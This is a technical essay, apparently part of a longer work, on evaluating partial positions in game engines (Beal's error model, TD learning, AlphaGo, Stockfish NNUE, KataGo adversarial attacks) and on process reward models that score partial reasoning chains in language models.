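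Beal's own model, from 1980, is simple enough to work through. Every position has $b$ moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. The static evaluation gets a position wrong with a small probability $p$, and its errors are independent. A position is lost only if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. If the share of lost positions $k$ is the same at every level, then

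$$k = (1-k)^b$$

There are three cases when the program looks one ply ahead:

- **Every move loses.** This happens with probability $k$. A single wrong evaluation makes one of the moves look like a win, so the chance of an error is about $bp$.
- **Exactly one move wins.** This happens with probability $bk^2/(1-k)$. The program goes wrong if it misjudges that move, which has probability $p$.
- **Several moves win.** The program would have to misjudge all of them at once, which is so unlikely that the model ignores it.

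Adding the cases gives the error rate after one ply of search:

$$p' \approx k \cdot bp + \frac{bk^2}{1-k}\,p = \frac{bk}{1-k}\,p$$

| Moves per position | Error rate after one ply, relative to static evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

The growth compounds, so with 40 moves per position, a four-ply search multiplies the error rate by about 63. This happens because the program takes the best score, and each of the $b$ moves from a losing position is another chance for an error to produce a false win.

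Real chess programs do not behave like this. Beal traced the discrepancy to the assumption that good and bad positions are scattered at random through the tree. In a real game, positions that follow from the same position tend to have similar values. For example, a player who is a queen ahead still wins after most moves.

Beal's improved model clusters results, so that in a fraction $f$ of positions all moves lead to the same result. When every move loses, misjudging one still produces a false win. But one ply further up, the opponent often has many other winning moves, so misjudging one of them does not change the result. With 16 moves per position, Beal's equations multiply the error at each ply by about 2.2 without clustering, just below 1 at $f = 0.3$, and about 0.38 at $f = 0.5$, where deeper search quickly becomes more reliable.

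Beal measured clustering in the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, where the true result of every position is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all the moves led to the same result in 17,773 of 20,643 positions. If results were scattered at random, this would happen in only about a quarter of positions. Beal estimated $f$ at 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the pawn's column, far above the level needed for search to help. This endgame is a tiny part of chess and has only two possible results, but it supports the explanation, as does the long record of stronger play from deeper search.

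Clustering also helps explain where extra search is most useful. In Beal's model, an error at a winning position matters when only one move wins, which is the situation singular extensions are designed to detect. According to Anantharaman, as quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Schrüfer proved that if a game tree contains too many singular moves, then beyond a certain depth, searching every move more deeply gives worse results than a shallower search.

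Beal also used the idea of error rates to design a search without a fixed depth. In *consistency search*, the program compares the static evaluation of a position with the score it gets by looking one ply further. It accepts the score if the two agree and otherwise keeps searching. Two independent estimates that are each wrong 1% of the time will both be wrong only about once in 10,000 cases, so agreement is strong evidence that the score is right. Beal showed that ordinary capture search is a special case in which the evaluation is the piece count.

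This generalizes Shannon's advice. The program evaluates a position only where searching further would not change the evaluation, and keeps searching everywhere else. The method works only as well as the program can recognize stable positions. Beal's calculation requires the two estimates to have independent errors, which he acknowledged might not hold for capture search in chess. In the trapped-bishop line, the piece count and the capture search agree on a wrong evaluation.

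## Learned value functions in game engines

Quiescence search and extensions change which positions a program scores, but not how it scores them. A program can also improve its scoring rule by adjusting it to fit what happened later in its games. In Berliner's trapped-bishop line, the piece count gives the bishop its full value even when it is about to be lost. After learning from games in which trapped bishops were lost, a program can give the bishop a lower value without searching further, provided that its scoring rule includes a feature that distinguishes a trapped bishop from a free one.

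### Learning from the next position

Let $J(x,w)$ be a program's score for position $x$, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights $w$ are the adjustable numbers in the evaluation, such as the value of a bishop. A true value function gives the expected final result, so a position's value equals the average value of the positions that follow it. If a program's score tends to drop after some kind of position, its score for that kind of position was too high.

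Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, a paper on a chess program of that name, write the change between successive scores as

$$d_t = J(x_{t+1},w) - J(x_t,w)$$

This is the *temporal difference*. At the end of the game, the actual result $r$ takes the place of the next score.

To learn from the difference, the program treats the next score as a fixed target and tries to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(J(x_{t+1},w) - J(x_t,w)\right)^2$. The slope of this error with respect to the weights is $-d_t \nabla J(x_t,w)$, where $\nabla J$ lists how much the score changes with each weight. A small step of size $\alpha$ in the downhill direction gives

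$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, d_t \nabla J(x_t,w)$$

The program could instead use the final result as the target for every position. The error at position $x_t$ is then $r - J(x_t,w)$, which equals the sum of all the temporal differences from there to the end, because the scores in between cancel. Richard Sutton's TD($\lambda$) algorithm covers both rules and everything between them. It multiplies each later difference by another factor of $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1:

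$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \nabla J(x_t,w) \sum_{j=t}^{N-1} \lambda^{j-t} d_j$$

With $\lambda = 0$ only the next score matters, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the final result does.

Suppose White's score is 0.2 before a bishop retreats, 0.4 after the retreat and −0.6 once a pawn has trapped the bishop. White then loses, for a final score of −1. The three differences between successive scores are +0.2, −1.0 and −0.4. For simplicity, assume each position has its own weight and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum for the first position is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.4, so its score drops by 0.04.

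| Position | Old score | New score, $\lambda = 0$ | New score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | New score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retreat | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After the retreat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| After the pawn advance | −0.60 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first score rises because the next position still looked good. If the same game were repeated, that score would rise again and start falling only in the third game. Information about the loss moves back one position at a time, through the same kind of chain in which Park and colleagues found errors accumulating. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches every position at once, but each position's score is then lowered for the loss, even if the decisive blunder came much later and was unrelated to that position.

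In a real program, the value function uses shared weights to score different positions. Training it on one position with a trapped bishop therefore changes the scores of many positions it was never trained on, which is useful if those positions really are similar.

### Checkers, backgammon and chess

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways of using information from beyond the search cut-off. In the first, the program stored positions with the scores its searches had given them. If a later search stopped at a stored position, the program used the stored score instead of a new static evaluation. A three-ply search that ended at a position already searched to three ply was in effect six ply deep.

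Samuel's second method was an early form of temporal-difference learning. The program compared its score for a position with the score that a search produced one turn later, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. Because it did not use the final result of the game, it could have made the scores match by giving every position the same score, which would be useless. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces. After eight to ten hours of play, the program could play better checkers than Samuel.

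Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, replaced the hand-chosen terms with a neural network and learned backgammon by playing against itself. The first version looked only one ply ahead. It scored every position it could reach in one move and chose the best, so it relied on the learned score to account for nearly all later play. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games and searching two ply, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

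Learning a value function proved harder in other board games than in backgammon. Baxter and colleagues explain that backgammon is fast to play, that similar positions have similar values, and that the dice lead the program into varied positions. The dice also create so many continuations that human opponents may be unable to look far ahead either. In chess, a small network could not order moves well from a one-ply search, because a single capture or threat can reverse the value of a position.

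TDLeaf($\lambda$) trains the evaluation together with the search. The score that minimax gives the current position is the static evaluation of a distant leaf, the position reached at the end of the search if both sides choose their best moves. TDLeaf($\lambda$) applies the temporal-difference rule to these leaves instead of the positions on the board, so the evaluation learns from the kind of position it has to score.

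KnightCap began with standard piece values, every other weight at zero, and a rating of 1650 on an internet chess server. After 308 games in three days, it reached about 2150, the level of a human master. The companion paper, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, reports a final rating of 2110, a difference within the ratings' noise of about 50 points. When the program learned from positions on the board instead of the leaves of its search, it gained 200 points in 300 games. In backgammon, 50,000 games of TDLeaf training produced no measurable gain over a network already trained by the ordinary method.

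KnightCap's learning also depended on good initial piece values and good opponents. When every piece started at the value of a pawn, the program gained only about 300 rating points in more than 1,000 games. A version that learned from 600 games against itself lost 89–11 to the version that had learned online. Chess has no dice to vary the games, so a program that always plays the same way sees many nearly identical games when it plays itself.

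An adjustment to KnightCap's learning rule shows how a position's learned value depends on who plays the rest of the game. A rise in the program's score could mean that the earlier score was too low or that the opponent had blundered. KnightCap therefore learned from an increase only if it had predicted the opponent's move. Otherwise it might have learned to overrate positions that were good only against weak opponents.

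KnightCap still lost regularly to faster programs that searched deeper. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation could fix this, because the evaluation would have to predict tactics from the position alone. The learned weights mostly helped with lasting features such as castling and pawn structure. These features are closer to Berliner's examples of a knight on e5 and an open file than to a queen that the opponent can capture on the next move.

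### AlphaGo's value network

Counting pieces does not give even a rough evaluation of a Go position, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with both difficulties. DeepMind researchers first trained a *policy network*, which assigns a probability to each move, to imitate strong human players. They improved it through games against itself, then trained a *value network* to predict who would win if the improved policy played both sides.

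The first version of AlphaGo's value network was trained on every position from a collection of human games. All the positions in a game share the same result, so a 200-move game supplies 200 positions but only one independent result. Successive positions also differ by only one stone, so the network could memorize each game's winner without learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

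The researchers then generated 30 million games between copies of the policy network and took one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network fitted its training data less closely than before but predicted new games much better.

They also compared the network with rollouts on positions from games between human experts. They scored each position with either a single network evaluation or the average result of 100 games played from there to the end. The network's error was largest in the opening and fell as the game went on, as one would expect with fewer moves left and more territory settled. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts by a fast, simple policy, and came close to the accuracy of rollouts by the full policy network while using 15,000 times less computation.

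AlphaGo scored each new leaf of its Monte Carlo tree search by averaging the value network's score with the result of one fast rollout. It played better with this average than with either alone. A rollout is noisy and its moves are weak, but it continues past the leaf and can reach something the network missed.

### Averages and extremes

AlphaZero needed neither human games nor rollouts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that returns both a value $v$ and a set of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. The program plays both sides of each training game using Monte Carlo tree search with 800 simulations per move. When the game ends with result $z$, training reduces

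$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value toward the final result, as in temporal-difference learning with $\lambda = 1$. The second moves the move probabilities toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search effort each move received. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. As the network improves, the search plays better games, and the values reflect the results of stronger play.

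In chess, AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions from 44 million games, or about 65 positions per game, so AlphaGo's limit of one position per game was not a general requirement. The constant supply of new games and the need to predict moves with the same weights probably both made it harder for the network to memorize results.

AlphaZero had no quiescence search or check extensions. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

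Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging scores helped AlphaZero tolerate errors in its network. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores below each move, so errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. Suppose a search has reached five leaves. In the first case, White chooses among them, and all five are actually level. In the second, Black chooses, and the first leaf is actually lost for White.

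| Who chooses | True values | Noisy scores | Plain average | Minimax | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Black | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.14 | −0.9 | −1 |

Averaging is far better in the first case. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of five scores is too high by about $1.16\sigma$ on average, whereas the mean is unbiased and has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$. In the second case, averaging almost hides Black's winning reply.

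Monte Carlo tree search avoids much of this damage because it does not visit every reply equally. If 92 of 100 visits go to the winning reply and two to each of the others, the average falls to −0.82. With enough visits, the average approaches the minimax value. Averaging therefore helps most early in a search and where several moves are about equally good. Its benefit also depends on errors differing from leaf to leaf. If the network misjudges a feature shared by every position below a move, the average is as wrong as any single score.

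The match does not test this explanation because the two programs differed in evaluation, hardware and search. Silver and colleagues also observed that chess programs combining neural networks with alpha-beta search could not yet compete with faster, handcrafted ones, but this was no longer true three years later.

### Stockfish and quiet training positions

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an *efficiently updatable neural network* (NNUE) to its alpha-beta search. The network is small, and after a move the program recomputes only the parts that the move affects. According to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, the developers trained it on scores for millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth. When the search reaches its cut-off, the network estimates what a further search would have found. Samuel's stored positions could do this only for exact repeats,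 but a network can also score new positions.

Stockfish still needs the quiescence search even with the network. *General terms*, Stockfish's glossary for users, places this search at the end of the main search, and a comment in the source code gives its purpose as fighting the horizon effect. NCM, a site that tests each development version, lists a change to the quiescence search in April 2026 (*Dev Builds » 20260415-1815*). Stockfish 19 followed that September (*Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*).

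Because the search settles captures before it calls the network, the developers can leave most unsettled positions out of the training data. Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk explained the practice in January 2022 in *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, a forum thread started by the programmer nkg114mc. The trainer skipped a position if the king was in check or if the best move was a capture, which removed 20–40% of the data. As far as Sobczyk could remember, training on all positions had produced a network about 100 rating points weaker, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 36% against the stronger one. nkg114mc had seen a loss of 60 to 80 points with a simpler, linear evaluation in another program.

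Later filters were stricter. Stockfish's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue* reports using six-ply searches to find and remove positions whose best move was a capture. The new network gained about five points in a local test, but the developers had also dropped positions from the first 28 ply of each game, so the filter may not account for all of the gain. In February 2023 they also removed positions that probably had only one good move, according to the change log in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20230209-0650* (2023). Singular extensions detect such positions.

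The network learns to evaluate positions where nothing urgent is happening, and the search handles the rest. Because of the filtering, the network trains on few positions in the middle of an exchange, so its scores there are less reliable and quiescence search becomes more necessary.

Recent versions of Stockfish move some tactical information into the evaluation. The announcement of Stockfish 18 describes new network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. It also describes *correction history*, in which the program records the difference between a position's search value and its static evaluation, then uses it to correct the static scores of similar positions. The program doesn't record the difference if the king is in check or the best move is a capture, so this too is a correction for quiet positions. The method applies the principle of temporal-difference learning within a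 single game.

Stockfish's developers have also changed its training data. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Leela's values come from the results of complete games, so Stockfish's static score now includes information from far beyond any depth it could search. Stockfish remains at the top of computer chess, which shows that minimax can work very well with learned scores, even though it carries their errors to the root.

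### Looking ahead inside a network

Static evaluation can be hard to distinguish from search in a large neural network, because some of the network's internal calculations may represent future moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. They ran the network without its tree search on tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to solve without considering later moves. In the main test, they replaced the network's internal values for one square of the board with values from an altered position, and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing the values for squares of future moves in the best line had unusually large effects. They also found parts of the network that pass information between the squares of earlier and later moves. Using the network's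 internal values, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The first of these results is the most important because a classifier can find information that a network never uses. Replacing the values and seeing the network choose a different move shows that the information affects the output.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far and how well it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move emerges partway through the network's calculation but another move replaces it by the end. It concludes that learned preferences about which moves are usually good can override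 the look-ahead even when the look-ahead works normally.

So a learned score can include some search, but the network's fixed number of layers limits it. The network does the same amount of calculation for every position, whereas a tree search can continue when a line is still unsettled. The experiments also examined only Leela's choice of moves on selected puzzles, and a network's value estimates may rely on look-ahead to a different degree.

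### Rare positions in Go

In March 2016, AlphaGo won the first three games of a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but lost the fourth. On move 78 of that game, Lee placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the center, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

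Its policy network had reportedly given Lee's move a probability of about one in 10,000. This matters because AlphaGo's search used a different selection rule from the basic UCT formula. It chose the move $a$ in position $s$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move. After 10,000 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of $0.01c$. A move with a probability of 0.5 still has the same bonus after 4,999 visits. If the two moves look equally good otherwise, the search tries the likely one about 5,000 times before it tries the unlikely one at all.

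This may explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for the move, but it cannot explain the next eight moves, when Lee's stone was already on the board. The value network must also have misjudged the resulting fight, and the search did not go deep enough to correct it.

*Ladders* are a more familiar difficulty, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and each move forces the reply. The chase can last dozens of moves, and a single stone near the far edge may decide whether the group escapes. Human beginners learn to read ladders early because there are almost no choices to consider. Ladders are harder for a network because the outcome depends on a precise relation between distant points. AlphaGo's designers supplied ladder information as an input. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only from its own games, mastered ladders surprisingly late in training.

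The clearest failures involve groups of stones that form a closed loop. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by self-play. The attacker lets KataGo build what looks like an overwhelming lead and surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually encircles the surrounding stones and captures them. A human player could easily see the danger and save the stones, but KataGo does not respond until it is too late.

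The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it is otherwise a poor player. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* quotes KataGo's creator, David Wu, as suggesting that programs like KataGo struggle to judge whether circular groups are safe, and that these groups are normally very rare.

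Averaging cannot remove this error because the circular group is present in nearly every position the search examines, and the network misjudges them all in the same direction until the capture is close. Wu later added positions of this kind to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

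Friedel's trick against his 1983 chess computer depended on consequences too distant for the program's search, while the attack on KataGo exploits positions that rarely arise in self-play. A program learns from self-play to value common long-term features, including many whose consequences lie well beyond its search. But it gets few corrections for positions that neither side has a reason to create, so an opponent that looks for them can find errors that millions of ordinary games never exposed.

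## What a score on a partial reasoning chain measures

Scores on partial reasoning chains don't all estimate the same thing, unlike evaluations in game engines, which all estimate the result of the game. Researchers use the name "process reward model" (PRM) both for models that judge the steps so far and for models that estimate the chance of a correct final answer (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). The two kinds of score usually agree, since mistakes tend to lead to wrong answers. When they disagree, a search will keep different prefixes depending on which kind its PRM has learned to give.

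### Three targets and the change across a step

The strictest target is whether a prefix $z$ is free of errors:

$$C(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no step in } z \text{ contains an error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a measure that depends only on what the model has already written, the value of a prefix $z$, written $Q_\rho(z)$, also depends on what comes next. If right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, it is the probability that a specified model $\rho$ will reach a right answer when it continues from $z$.

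A third target is whether the prefix is *viable*, meaning that at least one continuation reaches a correct answer. With $U_x(Y)$ again standing for the worth of a finished answer $Y$ to question $x$,

$$W(z) = \max_{Y \text{ extending } z} U_x(Y)$$

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not multiples of 3. In one attempt, it starts with the sum of all the numbers, 5,050, and sets out to subtract the multiples of 3, but counts 34 of them instead of 33. It usually corrects this mistake when it adds them up, and it finishes correctly from there 85% of the time. In another attempt, it adds the 67 numbers one by one. It has made no mistake so far, but it finishes correctly from there only 10% of the time.

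| Prefix | No error so far, $C$ | Chance of success, $Q$ | Viable, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip that the model usually corrects | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Sound approach that it rarely completes | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

A search that can keep only one prefix keeps the long addition if it ranks by $C$ and the miscounted shortcut if it ranks by $Q$. Ranking by $W$ does not separate the two, and it separates very few prefixes in free text, because a model can always write that everything so far was wrong and start again. $W$ becomes informative only if length is limited or if it counts only continuations that a particular model has a real chance of writing. Some decoding methods rate a prefix by its best extension.

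*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposed a fourth quantity. It argued that a process reward should measure how much a step $s$ changes the chance of success:

$$A_\mu(z,s) = Q_\mu(z,s) - Q_\mu(z)$$

Here $Q_\mu(z,s)$ is the value after adding the step. The change in value is the step's *advantage*, which equals the temporal difference from which KnightCap learned, but with true values instead of estimates. If the shortcut had a value of 0.95 before the miscount, the miscount's advantage is −0.10. One more correct addition might raise the other attempt's value from 0.09 to 0.10, an advantage of +0.01. The sound step therefore has the higher advantage, even though its prefix is much less likely to succeed. The paper argues that using the advantage gives beam search and reinforcement learning a better balance between trying new approaches and exploiting good ones.

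The model $\mu$, which the paper calls the *prover*, should differ from the model that is searching or learning. Its strength also matters, because a single step hardly changes the chance of success for a model that almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In a toy task of learning a hidden sequence, a mediocre starting model reached 100% accuracy in 350 training rounds with a stronger prover. This supports using a different model as the prover, but the task used exact values, so the result doesn't account for the errors of a learned PRM.

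### Labeling steps with rollouts

Human annotators can judge $C$ directly, but their time is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, and produced their labels as follows:

1. They sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of two language models, removed duplicates, and split the solutions into steps.
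2. From the end of each step, another model, the *completer*, wrote eight continuations to a final answer.
3. They compared the eight answers with the known correct one.
4. They gave the step a label based on the number of matches.

If $k$ of $N$ continuations succeed, the two kinds of label are

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

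The soft label estimates the value of the prefix for the completer. The hard label is closer to viability, but it is based on a few attempts by one model rather than on all possible continuations. Neither label involves checking the step itself.

A hard label also depends on luck and on the number of rollouts, $N$. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a prefix gets the label "correct" with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

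| Success rate per rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With eight rollouts, the long addition is therefore labeled wrong about 43% of the time, although it contains no error. The miscount, with its 85% success rate, is almost always labeled correct. Soft labels are right on average but coarse. For the long addition, the label is 0 in 43% of cases, 0.125 in 38%, and at least 0.25 in the rest.

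Extra rollouts make soft labels better estimates of value, but they push hard labels toward marking every prefix correct. Wang and colleagues saw signs of both when they labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and became less accurate with more, apparently because of false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels. PRMs trained on either kind of label chose answers about equally well.

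A single wrong hard label can lead developers to misjudge a whole solution, because they usually treat the first step labeled 0 as the place where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a correct solution includes six steps from which the completer succeeds 25% of the time. At each of these steps, there is a 10% chance that all eight completions fail, so the chance that at least one step is wrongly labeled 0 is about 47%.

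### The completer's effect on the labels

Checking such labels requires human labels. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. At most five annotators examined each solution, and three had to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement.

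A PRM under test has to identify the earliest wrong step or find that there is none. If its accuracy is $a$ on solutions with errors and $b$ on solutions without them, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that accepts everything has $b = 100\%$ but $a = 0$, so it scores zero.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used these human labels to study how rollouts misplace the first error. They can place it too early if the completer is too weak to finish from a sound prefix, or too late if the completer repairs the original mistake and fails only after more have accumulated. The early placements were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved and, for a capable Qwen model, the late ones were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

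Their remedy was to divide a prefix's success rate by the completer's success rate from the question alone:

$$\hat{y}(z) = \min\left(\frac{Q_\rho(z)}{Q_\rho(x)},\, 1\right)$$

Dividing a model's success rate from a prefix by its success rate from the question gives a corrected label of 0.8 for a weak model with rates of 20% and 25%, and also for a strong model with rates of 72% and 90%. Ding and colleagues applied this correction near the apparent first error and trained only on problems that the completer solved fairly often. Their method raised a PRM's average ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. But the division corrects only for a completer's weakness, not for its ability to repair errors. If a model solves the addition problem 85% of the time from scratch, the miscounted prefix still gets a corrected label of 1.

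Larger completers do not necessarily help either. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. All seven models were between 61% and 67% accurate, and a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) used two completers to label the same 1,000 solutions. The completers agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions.

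Xie and colleagues conclude that rollouts are the wrong way to score a step, because whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. That is right for $C$, but some of the disagreement between models' labels is real information about $Q$, because two models can have different chances of success from the same prefix. Such labels become mistaken only when someone trains a PRM on them and then uses it to judge correctness.

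### Rollouts, judges and human annotators

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) ran the most direct comparison of label sources. They trained the same kind of PRM separately on rollout labels, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model asked to check each step, and on the human labels in PRM800K. The rollout and language-model labels covered the same 860,000 samples. The team measured how well each PRM found errors in ProcessBench and how often it picked a right answer from eight candidates across seven sets of problems.

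| Source of step labels | Samples | ProcessBench, average $F_1$ | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels was clearly better at finding errors than those trained on rollouts, with less than a third as much data as the larger rollout set. Its advantage came from the harder problems. It scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH, against 19.8 for rollouts, even though the annotators had seen only MATH problems. On GSM8K, rollouts scored higher, 74.0 to 68.2. This makes sense if completers rarely fail on easy problems, because repeated failures would then be good evidence of a mistake.

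In Best-of-8, the order of the first three rows reverses, but they are only one point apart, and the *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both measures. The most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, more often than the answer chosen by any of these PRMs. These results suggest that Best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

Best-of-N gives credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and right answers with wrong reasoning are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM that gives such a solution a low score is correct, but its Best-of-N result may drop. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on these solutions. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the error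 in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

They also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears, in more than 40% of solutions. Since a solution's lowest step score tends to decide its ranking, these PRMs worked largely as outcome reward models.

The two targets also call for different ways of combining step scores. Suppose a PRM estimates the probability $r_t$ that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps were. Gadetsky and colleagues write the log-probability that the first error is at step $j$ as

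$$\log p(j) = \log(1-r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t$$

Multiplying step scores makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct. For example, if the steps of a three-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, and the probability that the solution has no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22.

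Multiplying the values of each step is not a sound way to score a solution, because each value already takes the rest of the solution into account. Suppose a right solution has values of 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, because its key idea comes in the third step, and a doubtful one has 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.081 and 0.108, so the doubtful solution ranks higher by product, while the right one ranks higher by last score. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollouts selected answers best when they used the last score, whereas those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum.

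### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the judge through *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

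The filter tends to discard the cases where the two targets differ. If a judge catches the miscount, its label will contradict the rollouts, and the filter will drop that solution. The filter keeps the long addition only if at least one of its eight rollouts succeeds. Most of the remaining solutions are suitable examples for either target, because a wrong step in them is also one from which the completer cannot recover.

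Two further results suggest that the filtered PRM was learning correctness. Before filtering, hard and soft labels worked about equally well, but afterward hard labels were clearly better. The researchers explain that soft labels give many fully correct steps a score below 1, which blurs the difference between right and wrong steps. They also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before labeling a step correct, and each increase in that number made the PRM worse. Under a rule of at least two successes in eight, the long addition would count as correct only 19% of the time.

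Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in Best-of-8, 1.4 points higher than choosing the most common answer. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench.

### Chains that correct themselves

ProcessBench tests only whether a model can identify the first error, because correctness is hard to define for the steps after it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that calculates $x = 2$ when the right value is 3. Later steps may apply algebra correctly and still be wrong because they use the wrong number. For this reason, developers commonly train PRMs only on the steps up to the first error.

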